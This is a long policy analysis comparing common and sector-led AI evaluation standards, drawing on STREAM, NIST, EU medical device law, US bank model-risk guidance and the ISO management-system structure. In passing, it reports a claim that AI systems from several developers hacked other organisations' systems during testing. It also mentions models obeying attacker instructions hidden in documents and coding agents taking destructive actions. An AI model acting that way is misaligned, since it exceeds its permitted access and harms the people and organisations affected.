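Medical journals offer a precedent for standardising reports but not tests. The CONSORT guidelines set out what researchers should disclose about a clinical trial, but researchers decide which treatment to study and which outcome to measure. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite CONSORT as a model for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and leading AI companies.

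STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. It covers a single domain, but most of its criteria contain nothing specific to chemistry or biology. The table shows what would have to change for the triage tool or the credit model.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that the test concerns; a sample question and answer | Replace the threat with the intended use and its possible harms |
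| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; who or what graded the answers | None |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompting techniques | Replace prompting with the preparation of input data |
| Model performance | 3 | Average score; uncertainty; number of runs | None |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' scores, or the reason for not using any | None |
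| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions; what would disprove them; time allowed for review before release | Replace forecasts of future performance with expected changes in patients or borrowers |

STREAM would need fewer changes for the coding agent, because the agent runs on a language model and its evaluators also have to describe prompts and safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward.

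Even where a criterion's wording stays the same, reports in different sectors would need different content to meet it. The human baseline for the triage tool would be experienced nurses. A lender might instead compare its model with the scoring formula it already uses, which STREAM allows if the report explains the choice. The criteria on graders would not apply to the credit model, since borrowers' repayments show whether its predictions were right.

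Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a test question that would help someone make a weapon. STREAM lets a developer withhold these details from the public if it gives them to an independent third party and includes a statement from that party in its report. A hospital supplier could use the same arrangement for patient records, and a software company could use it for security holes it has not yet fixed.

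Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared STREAM with three reports published in spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately, then worked with the third author to settle their differences. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment.

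Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23, but none met the other seven. No report included a sample question, gave full details of how the testers had prompted the model or specified what evidence would disprove its conclusions. Each company fell well short of the reports' combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

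These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. All three appeared before STREAM, so the study shows a need for a reporting standard but not whether companies would follow one. Applying such a standard also seems to take expertise, since Reed and colleagues found some subjective judgement unavoidable even with a detailed marking scheme.

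Better reports do not guarantee better tests. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation or the conclusions a developer draws from it. A supplier could describe a badly chosen test in full detail. A competent reader could at least recognise the problem from that description, but a small hospital may have no such reader.

### Can anyone compare the results?

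Suppose a hospital is choosing between three triage tools, and each supplier has designed its own assessment. One reports sensitivity on past records, another reports waiting times from a trial, and the third reports how often doctors agreed with its tool. All three reports may be honest and complete, but the hospital cannot use them to rank the tools. Each supplier may also have chosen the assessment its tool was most likely to pass.

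Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardised testing tools and consistent checks against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor, who runs Axiomatic AI, argues that AI systems are improving faster than people's ability to check them. As evidence of the danger, he cites disclosures in summer 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' systems during testing.

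NIST's own work includes common tests as well as custom ones. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers will find it harder to train a model for questions they cannot see. The programme begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISSI, a part of NIST. These tests cover selected fields, so they are compatible with the view that no single set of tests can serve every sector, but they show that AI is not changing too fast for anyone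 to build a common test.

Defenders of custom tests can reply that a misleading comparison is worse than none. A hospital that knows it cannot compare three reports may run its own trial, but one that trusts a misleading ranking will buy the wrong tool. NIST has criticised common benchmark practice on similar grounds. Executive Gov reports that, in a publication on statistical models, NIST criticises evaluations that conflate different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty adequately.

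Reed and colleagues give the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and its older model o1 scored 59%. A reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in this area. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish between the two models.

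Reed and colleagues' own comparison has the same problem. They add human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's results to make the results easier to interpret. But on the virology test, the experts took the harder version and Gemini took the easier one, which makes the model look better by comparison. They disclose the difference in a note, but a reader who looks only at the chart would miss it.

This example also supports standardising tests. The misleading result came from an unsuitable version of the test, and SecureBio corrected it by giving both models the same, better test. With full reporting, readers could have suspected a problem, but they could not have learned that o3 was ahead by nine points.

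Even a well-run common test can mislead if its cases differ from those a buyer will meet. Suppose tool A flags 99% of urgent patients with typical symptoms but only 80% of those with unusual ones, while tool B flags 95% of both groups. On a common test with 900 typical and 100 unusual urgent cases, tool A has a sensitivity of 97.1% and tool B 95%. In a hospital where 40% of urgent patients have unusual symptoms, perhaps because many are elderly, tool A would flag only 91.4% and tool B would still flag 95%, so the hospital should buy tool B even though tool A scored higher on the common test.

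The hospital could solve this problem if both suppliers gave separate results for the two groups. It could then weight the results by its own mix of patients and see that tool B suited it better. But both suppliers would have to draw the line between typical and unusual symptoms in the same place and test enough patients in each group. A general rule that reports should break down their results does not specify where to draw that line. Emergency doctors would have to decide which symptoms count as unusual, just as credit specialists would have to decide which groups of borrowers a lender should report separately.

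## The case for standards led by each sector

Supporters of sector-led standards argue that if emergency doctors have to decide which symptoms count as unusual, they and their regulators should write the rest of the assessment too. Rules for the triage tool would be part of medical device law, and rules for the credit model would be part of bank supervision, with no general AI rules on top.

### Tolerable error depends on use

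A tool that estimates risk needs a cut-off above which it flags a patient, and the right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose doctors judge that missing an urgent patient does 99 times as much harm as wrongly flagging a non-urgent one. If a patient has a probability *p* of being urgent, the expected harm is 99*p* without a flag and 1 − *p* with one. These are equal when *p* is 1%, so the tool should flag every patient above that risk. If nurses catch half of the urgent patients the tool misses, a miss does half as much harm on average, and the cut-off rises to about 2%.

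By the same reasoning, a lender that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default should lend only when the risk of default is below 10%.

A general standard could print the formula, but only people in each field know the costs to put into it.

This argument also applies within a sector, however. Nurses will catch more misses in some hospitals than in others. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* likewise notes that similar models at two banks may present different risks. A medical or banking regulator would therefore also have to leave some of the numbers open.

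### The profession's expertise

The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 doctors, has run an institute for AI in radiology since 2017. It recognises imaging practices that use AI safely and keeps a registry of how AI tools perform in everyday clinical work. A general standards committee would struggle to collect this data.

The American College of Radiology (2025) drew on this work when NIST asked for comments on its outline for a testing standard. The college said the outline concentrated on evaluation before release and gave too little attention to monitoring afterwards, including checks for data drift, which is a change in the data that a system receives. For example, the triage tool might miss more patients after a new virus changed the symptoms that people arrive with.

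The college also warned that people in health care, including regulators, may use "validation" for what NIST and ISO would call "evaluation". A hospital that bought a "validated" triage tool might assume that someone had checked whether it met the needs of emergency departments, when the supplier had only scored it on old records.

But the college's position was close to a common core with a medical profile. It accepted that the standard would cover all sectors, including medicine, and asked NIST to link it to the AI Risk Management Framework. It added that any later version for US health care would have to take account of the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

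European doctors have asked for general AI rules. CPME represents national medical associations with 1.7 million doctors, and HOPE represents hospitals and health services. Their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026) urges EU legislators to keep medical devices under the AI Act. They argue that device law was not made for adaptive systems that learn from data and does not address AI agents. They also want developers to train medical AI on data validated for health care, so they expect general duties to have medical content. If professions should decide because of their expertise, these doctors' choice of a general law counts against the sector-led view.

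### Liability and incident reporting

Existing regimes also deal with what happens after an injury. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a manufacturer must be able to pay claims for defective products, and the authorities run a system for reporting serious incidents. The EU introduced the duty to cover claims after the PIP scandal, in which a French company sold defective breast implants. The German Medical Association (2026) says that patients in France received compensation because French law required insurance, but that this insurance did not cover patients elsewhere. A general AI standard is no substitute for such a duty, since a supplier could follow the standard and still be unable to pay an injured patient.

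But legislators can remove these protections. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act and relying on device law instead. The same proposal would delete the manufacturer's duty to cover claims. The German Medical Association objects that compensation becomes more important when the checks before sale become lighter.

Device law also leaves a gap in the hospital's duties. The AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to oversee it and control the data they enter. According to the German Medical Association, the Medical Devices Regulation has no concept of a deployer. If nurses on the night shift enter too few vital signs and the triage tool misses a heart attack, the manufacturer may have done nothing wrong, and device law would not hold the hospital to the AI Act's duty to control its input data.

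A general law can also use a sector's reporting system without replacing it. *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (BEUC, 2026), a joint letter from consumer, medical and hospital groups, points out that the AI Act already links its health incident reports to the reporting system for medical devices.

### The cost of a second layer

Medical device makers complain instead that the AI Act makes them do similar work twice. Most AI devices in the EU already need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to certify products. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, calls the requirements of device law "fit-for-purpose" and argues that a further layer of AI rules adds complexity and may delay patients' access to new technology without improving safety.

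MedTech Europe's *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation* (2025) notes that device law and the AI Act both require manufacturers to manage risks, and that the general AI standards now in preparation may conflict with the risk standards device makers already follow. The laws also use different terms for a change big enough to need a new assessment. If the triage tool's supplier retrained it on last winter's records, it would have to determine whether this was a "significant change" under device law and a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. If assessors interpreted the terms differently, a routine update could trigger an unnecessary reassessment. MedTech Europe expects small companies to find such complexity particularly hard.

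Clinical studies are another example. Device law allows suppliers to test unfinished devices on patients before selling them. The AI Act has no explicit exemption for these devices, so MedTech Europe fears that a supplier might have to meet all of the Act's requirements before running the study that shows whether its device works.

The BEUC letter replies that the AI Act already avoids much of the duplication. A manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents, sign one declaration of conformity and combine its quality-management procedures. These provisions answer the complaint about paperwork, but they do not reconcile two different definitions of a major change.

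MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supports a European Parliament plan to keep the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging. Notified bodies that specialise in devices would check them as part of the existing procedure. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) counters that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. The effect depends largely on how binding the copied requirements are. Under its December 2025 proposal, the Commission would have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements when writing rules for AI devices. The German Medical Association wants this changed to "include", because the current wording would let the Commission weaken the requirements.

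MedTech Europe also prefers international ISO and IEC standards to purely European ones, and wants the Commission to confirm that a company can meet the AI Act's risk-management duties by following its sector's risk standards. It objects mainly to a second set of legal duties. A sector regulator could still adopt a common technical standard for measuring robustness, so the industry's position is closer to a layered standard than the dispute over the AI Act suggests.

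Nobody can yet measure the costs or benefits of applying both laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to keep devices under the AI Act but postpone its high-risk requirements for them until August 2028. Until then, the industry's claim that the second layer adds no safety and its opponents' claim that patients would be less safe without it are both predictions.

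### How US regulators supervise bank models

Banking has a longer record of sector-led assessment. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on the risks of models, known as SR 11-7. The two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

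The new guidance, SR 26-2, describes three parts of validation, which a bank could apply to the credit model as follows:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. They might find that the developers used only the records of past borrowers, so the model has never learned from anyone whom the bank refused.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare predictions with what happened. If 12% of borrowers in the "5%" band default, the bank may have to recalibrate or rebuild the model.
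- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still works when its products, customers or market conditions change, as they would in a recession.

The regulators also want "effective challenge" from people who understand the model, are independent enough to criticise it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. How much scrutiny a model needs depends on its materiality, meaning how much of the bank's business relies on it and for what purpose. A model that prices every mortgage needs more scrutiny than one that sorts marketing emails.

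All this would be useful to a hospital too, and little of it is specific to lending. The guidance sets no maximum error for a credit model, and each bank compares the results with performance thresholds it has set itself. Supporters of both layered and sector-led standards expect people in the sector to supply the numbers that a general standard cannot, but here the sector's regulators have left that task to each bank.

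The regulators also define model risk by its "adverse financial consequences". A bank loses little when its model wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. Other US laws prohibit discrimination in lending, but a validator who looked only for financial risk could miss the harm to applicants. Alongside the new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, whose appendix covered both the bank's soundness and its compliance with the law.

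Sector regulators have an advantage over standards committees because their examiners can inspect a bank and demand changes. According to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*, examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. Regulators have now eased that pressure and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

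SR 26-2 covers the credit model if it is a conventional statistical one, but excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* observes that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agents on their own. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

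In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The OCC suggests making controls stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

The OCC took less than seven months to address the systems that the April guidance left out, while NIST's testing standard was still an outline a year after NIST published that outline. But the OCC had an easier task, because it was advising its own examiners and did not need an international committee to agree. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks.

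### Coding agents have no sector of their own

The OCC can ask about a coding agent only at a bank it supervises. Suppose a bank, the maker of the triage tool and a games studio all use the same agent. Before the bank deploys it, an OCC examiner may want to know which systems the agent can change and when a person has to approve its actions. The device maker has to consider whether the agent's edits amount to a significant change to the triage tool. The games studio has no safety regulator to raise these questions, although the agent could delete its customers' data just as easily.

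A sector-led approach depends on an established body with the authority to write rules and enforce them, and software engineering has no such body. No single regulator approves software in general. Software engineers have professional associations, but most can work without a licence, so the profession does not control who enters the field the way doctors do in medicine.

Supporters could reply that regulated customers will set the standard for everyone else. If banks refuse to buy an agent until its developer has tested it for destructive actions, the games studio gets a safer agent too. That may well happen for failures that banks care about, but a bank has less reason to ask whether the agent writes secure code for games. The studio may also never see the results of the tests the bank required.

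Separate assessments would also repeat work. If the bank and the device maker both capped destructive actions at 0.1%, each would have to pay for about 3,000 clean runs, even to test the same version of the agent on the same tasks. To share results, they would have to agree on what counts as a destructive action and how to run the test, which would amount to a small common standard.

### Recurring risks, small sectors and general-purpose models

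Some risks are much the same in every field. For example, an attacker can alter an X-ray, a loan applicant's bank statement or a file in a software project so that an AI system misreads it. A supporter of sector-led rules can argue that the resulting harm still differs by sector, and that each sector already has rules on security. Under the OCC's framework, examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit. Sectors can also borrow methods from each other without a common rule, as surgeons and drug-safety specialists do when they both use the rule of three.

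However, a sector can be slow to borrow rules from elsewhere. The Commission's reform of medical device law would make manufacturers report security weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting. The German Medical Association supports this because manufacturers of other products already have to do so. Medicine has one of the most developed product safety regimes, but on this point it fell behind the general rules.

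Small sectors may have nobody to write or enforce a standard. Few professions could build a registry like the American College of Radiology's. Even the medical device industry has run short of assessors. According to MedTech Europe, the EU extended the deadlines for its current device laws four times, largely because it took too long to authorise enough assessors, known as notified bodies. MedTech Europe blames the AI Act for adding to the demand for them, but the earlier delays arose under device law alone.

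Organizations within a sector can pool effort and keep the rules proportionate. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes an example from the umbrella group for US state bank regulators. The group's members supervise about 79% of US banks, and it has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for their examiners, so each state does not have to write its own. This works because all the members supervise banks. Veterinary clinics that wanted rules for an animal triage tool would have to borrow them from human medicine and work out which ones suited animals. If many small sectors borrowed the same text, it would serve as a common core, but one written for only one field.

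General-purpose models raise the same difficulty as coding agents, but on a larger scale, because one model can summarise a patient's notes, assess a loan application and write code. According to *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026), banks are already racing to understand the risks of such systems. Supporters of sector-led rules have a good answer in the OCC's approach, which lets an examiner assess each use by its consequences. For example, a mistake in a summary that a doctor checks is less dangerous than the same mistake in an automatic prescription, even if the same model made both.

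That reply works less well for faults in the model itself. Suppose a model tends to obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The hospital, the bank and the software company would all have the same weakness, and each would have to look for it with less information than the developer has. US regulators expect banks to validate models they buy, but acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods. They also advise each bank to consider what would happen if several of its models failed for the same reason, but a bank cannot see how many hospitals and other banks depend on the same model.

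## How ISO management-system standards handled sector versions

A shared core would help hospitals and banks deal with a fault in a model they both use only if their sector versions of the standard remained based on that core. Industries have been adapting ISO's general standards for running an organisation since the 1990s, and their experience provides some evidence on whether that would happen.

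The most relevant of these general standards are ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, which both apply to any sector. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001 and 31,000 for ISO 13485, which adapts ISO 9001 to medical devices. The ISO 9001 count was only 838,000 a year earlier, so changes in reporting probably account for much of the rise.

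The table lists three documents that extended these standards and one that set rules for such extensions.

| Document | Subject | Relationship to the core | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Quality management for medical devices | Grew out of ISO 9001 but keeps an older structure | 2016 edition in force |
| IATF 16949 | Quality management for the car industry | Adds to ISO 9001 and does not work without it | 2016 edition in force, revision under way |
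| ISO/IEC 27009 | Rules for writing sector versions of ISO/IEC 27001 | Did not let additions invalidate the core | Withdrawn in May 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27701 | Privacy management | Extended ISO/IEC 27001 until 2025, now standalone | 2025 edition in force |

### The harmonized structure

ISO's rules for its committees include Annex SL, which prescribes a template called the harmonized structure for management-system standards (ISO/IEC, 2021). The template consists of identical clause numbers, clause titles and core text, and common terms and definitions. In a draft from ISO (2023), the letters XXX mark the places where a committee inserts its subject, such as energy or food safety.

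After three introductory clauses on scope, references and definitions, the template has seven clauses of requirements. The supplier of the triage tool could apply them to its work on AI roughly as follows:

- Clause 4, context: decide which products the management system covers and whose needs it has to consider, such as those of hospitals and patients.
- Clause 5, leadership: set a policy and assign responsibilities.
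- Clause 6, planning: assess the risks and set objectives.
- Clause 7, support: provide staff, training and documents.
- Clause 8, operation: carry out the plans.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: monitor the results, run internal audits and have managers review them.
- Clause 10, improvement: correct whatever went wrong.

A lender could follow the same seven clauses, because none of them depends on what the organisation makes or sells.

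ISO introduced the template to make its management standards more consistent, especially for organisations that want one system to satisfy several standards. The rules also call for standards that make combined audits easier. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that Dynascale, a technology group with clients in finance, retail and shipping, obtained certificates for information security and AI management after a combined audit. This shows that the arrangement can work, though one firm's experience does not show how much time or money a shared structure saves.

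Committees may add paragraphs, subclauses, notes and examples to the template, and they may strengthen a shared requirement, but their additions may not contradict the template or undermine its intent. While drafting, a committee must show the shared text in blue and its own text in black so reviewers can see what it has added.

A committee that wants to change or delete shared text must cite exceptional circumstances in its field and justify the change in a report to ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees the committees. A coordinating group reviews these reports for trends, so repeated objections can lead to a change in the template. A layered AI standard could use a similar procedure. Sector profiles normally could not weaken the core, but a sector with an unusual problem could publicly request an exception, so that other sectors could see the request.

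The template is a tool for writing standards on different subjects, while a sector version adapts one finished standard to one industry. ISO/IEC defines a sector-specific standard as one that gives additional requirements or guidance for applying a general management-system standard to a sector. A sector profile would do something similar for AI.

ISO discourages sector versions of its management-system standards. Under its rules, a general standard should be broad enough to "eliminate or minimize the need for sector-specific variances". Anyone who proposes a sector version must explain what they did to avoid needing one, and the Technical Management Board must approve that explanation before the proposal goes to a vote. Supporters of AI profiles, by contrast, assume that most sectors will need their own.

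### Medical devices

The timeline in Emergo by UL (2022) dates the first edition of ISO 13485 to 1996, two years after the 1994 edition of ISO 9001. ISO (2016) explains that ISO 13485 emphasizes regulatory requirements, risk management and process validation more than ISO 9001 does.

According to Trevino (2026), in *The Standard You Stopped Reading In 1996 Just Rewrote Your 2030 Audit*, the committee for medical devices usually waits one revision cycle after a new idea appears in ISO 9001, tests whether regulators can accept it, and then adopts a narrower version. The two standards diverged further in 2016. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001 used the common template, but the device committee obtained a waiver and based its new edition on the 2008 text of ISO 9001.

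Two years later, the Technical Management Board reconsidered. It asked the committee to look at bringing the standard into the common structure and moved the next review forward by two years, according to *Insights on Upcoming Revisions to ISO 13485* (Mulero, 2018).

Device regulators objected. Pharma Intelligence's *'An Unnecessary Editorial Revision'* quotes a letter from David Boudreau, who headed Canada's medical devices bureau and chaired the regulators' council of the Medical Device Single Audit Program. The programme lets a manufacturer satisfy the quality rules of the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan and Australia with one audit that follows ISO 13485.

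Boudreau mainly argued that the common template included concepts, such as business risk, that device regulators have no legal power to control. For example, a regulator can make the triage tool's supplier reduce the risk that the tool will miss a heart attack, but it has no obvious authority over the risk that the supplier will lose its largest customer. Boudreau warned that regulators might have to exclude parts of the revised standard or write their own version.

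He also argued that the change would cost a lot and achieve little. Manufacturers were still moving to the 2016 edition, and the audit programme would have had to rewrite its procedures and retrain its auditors. He wrote that people might see the revision as merely editorial if its only purpose was to match the common format.

ISO 13485 still uses the older structure. ISO confirmed the 2016 edition after a review in 2025, and TÜV NORD expects no revision before April 2030 (*ISO 13485:2016 reconfirmed*, 2026). By then, device makers will still be using a structure from 2008, although ISO 9001 has had two new editions since that year. The latest was published on 16 September 2026, according to Global ACI (2026), an international accreditation body.

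Ireland's standards authority surveyed people who work with ISO 13485, and 59% of the 51 respondents wanted to leave it unchanged (NSAI, 2025). They valued its acceptance by regulators in several parts of the world. Some respondents wanted closer alignment with ISO 9001 because many organisations have to apply both standards, while others opposed it. The survey had few responses, all from one country, so it is better evidence of why users hold these views than of how many do.

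The medical sector therefore gave up some consistency with other industries to gain consistency between countries. That was reasonable for a manufacturer that sells only medical devices in five markets, but it is less convenient for a software company that sells to both hospitals and banks.

US law now makes the choice harder to reverse. The Food and Drug Administration incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 into its own rules. Trevino attributes this to the committee's refusal to adopt the common template. If ISO publishes a new edition, the agency will have to repeat its rule-making, which can take years, or keep enforcing the old text. Trevino expects the next edition to borrow ideas from the new ISO 9001, such as its requirements on quality culture, but to keep its own structure.

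This separation also affects AI management. In ISO 13485, clause 7 covers making the product, whereas in the common template it covers staff, training and documents. A supplier adding AI management to its medical quality system would have to work out which parts correspond, while a bank that already used ISO/IEC 27001 would find the AI requirements under familiar headings.

ISO 13485 also fits software imperfectly. Respondents to the Irish survey said it focused on traditional manufacturing, and they asked for guidance on software and apps. A committee can therefore keep a sector version stable for regulators and still serve newer products in that sector poorly.

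### Cars

The car industry took over ownership of its sector version but kept it attached to ISO 9001. In 1999 the International Automotive Task Force (IATF), a group of car makers and trade associations, worked with ISO on a specification called ISO/TS 16949. They wanted to harmonise the assessment and certification systems that suppliers faced.

In October 2016, the International Automotive Task Force (IATF) replaced ISO/TS 16949 with its own standard, IATF 16949. ISO's *A New Evolution for Quality Management in the Automotive Industry* (2016) explains that IATF 16949 follows the structure and requirements of ISO 9001 and works only as a supplement to it. A parts supplier therefore uses both documents. The IATF also takes part in the ISO committee that writes ISO 9001, so it can see changes coming and try to influence them.

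ISO no longer controls the car industry's additions. IATF's *Supplemental Bulletin* (2016) states that IATF members hold the copyright in them, that the standard's name is a registered trademark, and that certification follows the IATF's own rules. According to BSI (2016), a British standards and certification body, many car makers and suppliers must comply with the standard.

The automotive industry has tried to keep its standard, IATF 16949, current with ISO 9001. IATF 16949 appeared 13 months after the 2015 edition of ISO 9001. The International Automotive Task Force plans a revision for mid-2027, less than a year after the latest ISO 9001, and intends to give companies the same final deadline for adopting both. Medical device makers will still be using the 2016 edition of their standard, ISO 13485, at that point.

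Differences in enforcement probably explain much of this contrast. Car makers are customers, so they can put almost any requirement into a supply contract, including one about business risk. Device regulators need legal authority for what they impose. A bank supervisor that adopted an AI profile would also need that authority, while a bank buying a coding agent could set its requirements by contract, much as car makers do.

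Car makers add their own requirements to both the shared core (ISO 9001) and the industry standard (IATF 16949). A supplier that sells to four car makers may have to follow both standards and four sets of customer requirements. IATF France's *New IATF Stakeholder Communiqué* (2026) says that users consistently identify these additions as a significant challenge. The IATF wants to find the requirements that several car makers share and move them into the industry standard where possible.

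The International Automotive Task Force has tried this before, incorporating common customer requirements into the 2016 edition of IATF 16949. Ten years later, customer-specific requirements remain one of the industry's most discussed problems. An AI profile for health care could have the same problem if every hospital group wrote its own conditions for triage tools. The profile would reduce the differences between buyers, but someone would have to keep collecting the additions and deciding which belonged in the shared text.

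### Information security and privacy

SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security, tried to regulate sector versions with a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27009. The first edition appeared in 2016 and the second in 2020, according to EVS's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 27009:2020* (2020).

According to IEC (2020), the standard allowed a sector version to add requirements to ISO/IEC 27001 and to refine or interpret the existing ones, as long as the result did not invalidate the original requirements. It allowed more freedom over controls, which are specific safeguards such as backups or access restrictions. A sector version could modify these as well as add to them.

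ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess its security risks. A hypothetical version for hospitals could have required the assessment to cover delays to treatment. It could also have changed an access control so that a doctor could open a locked record in an emergency. But it could not have exempted small clinics from assessing their risks.

The standard lasted less than seven years. SC 27 withdrew it on 3 May 2023 because few people used it, especially outside the subcommittee, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27009:2020*, a web page for security practitioners. The page welcomes the decision and argues that a single sentence could have replaced the standard.

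The rulebook was intended for the few committees that write sector versions, so its low use does not show that sectors had no need for them. The principle that additions must not undermine the core survives in Annex SL, where committees have to apply it as part of their normal procedure. An AI standard would probably do better to include a short rule of this kind in its core than to maintain a separate standard about writing profiles.

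The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 extended ISO/IEC 27001 to cover privacy. According to BSI, an organisation could use it only if it already had an information-security management system. A company that mainly wanted to show how it handled personal data therefore had to set up the wider security system first.

The second edition, published in October 2025, removed this condition. The one main change listed in ISO/IEC (2025) is that the committee redrafted the document as a standalone management-system standard. It has the same seven clauses as the common template and its own requirements for assessing and treating privacy risks. An organisation can still combine it with ISO/IEC 27001 but no longer has to.

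The new edition of ISO/IEC 27701 changed the legal relationship between the documents more than it changed the content. *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* (2025), from the certification company DNV, notes that the edition consists of elements from the old privacy standard, from ISO/IEC 27001, and from the companion guide to security controls for ISO/IEC 27001. DNV expects the change to make the standard accessible to more organisations.

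The drawback for buyers is that a privacy certificate no longer implies a full security management system. A hospital could once infer the second from the first, but now it has to ask the supplier. The two texts could also diverge, because a future change to ISO/IEC 27001 will not automatically change the requirements that the privacy committee copied.

Privacy is a subject, not a sector, so this is an imperfect precedent for a medical or financial profile. It does show how the work of meeting a large core can push an extension towards independence. If a small maker of triage software had to satisfy a long general AI standard before it could use the medical profile, it would have good reason to ask for a standalone medical standard, and less reason if the core were short.

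### Where the AI standards fit

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, its management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. It belongs to the same family as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, and covers matters such as transparency, bias, human oversight and risk. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems.

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists no sector version of ISO/IEC 42001 among the major projects of SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. The overview covers only some of the 44 standards SC 42 had published by July 2026 and the 48 it was developing, so a smaller project may exist. Europe has published EN 18286, a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act.

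A sector version for health care could require doctors to take part in risk assessments and managers to review every missed emergency. One for lending could require the lender to consider harm to the applicants it refuses. One for software development could require a company to keep a list of every system its coding agents can change and name the person who approves each permission.

However, none of these versions could contain a pass mark for the product, because Annex SL forbids management-system standards to include test methods or performance levels for the products and services of the organisations that use them. The hypothetical triage profile described earlier would break this rule because it set a minimum sensitivity of 95%. The accompanying core would also break it because it specified how to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

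Writers of a layered AI standard would therefore have to put its management requirements and its tests in separate documents, or write a combined document outside ISO's rules. SC 42 is taking the first approach. Its projects include ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for schemes that would assess AI systems themselves, and a series on testing AI.

The separation lets a committee revise a test for coding agents without reopening the rules on training staff, which change more slowly. But it also means that the shared clauses of ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are not a precedent for shared tests. Those clauses have stayed so similar partly because ISO left out the measurements and limits that are most likely to differ between medicine, finance and software engineering.

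### What a certificate says about performance

In July 2026 Suprema, which makes fingerprint readers and other building-access devices, announced that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that an independent auditor examined the company's policies, responsibilities, risk controls and oversight. A hospital and a bank could both use the certificate as evidence about Suprema's management, but each would still need to know how often the devices admit the wrong person.

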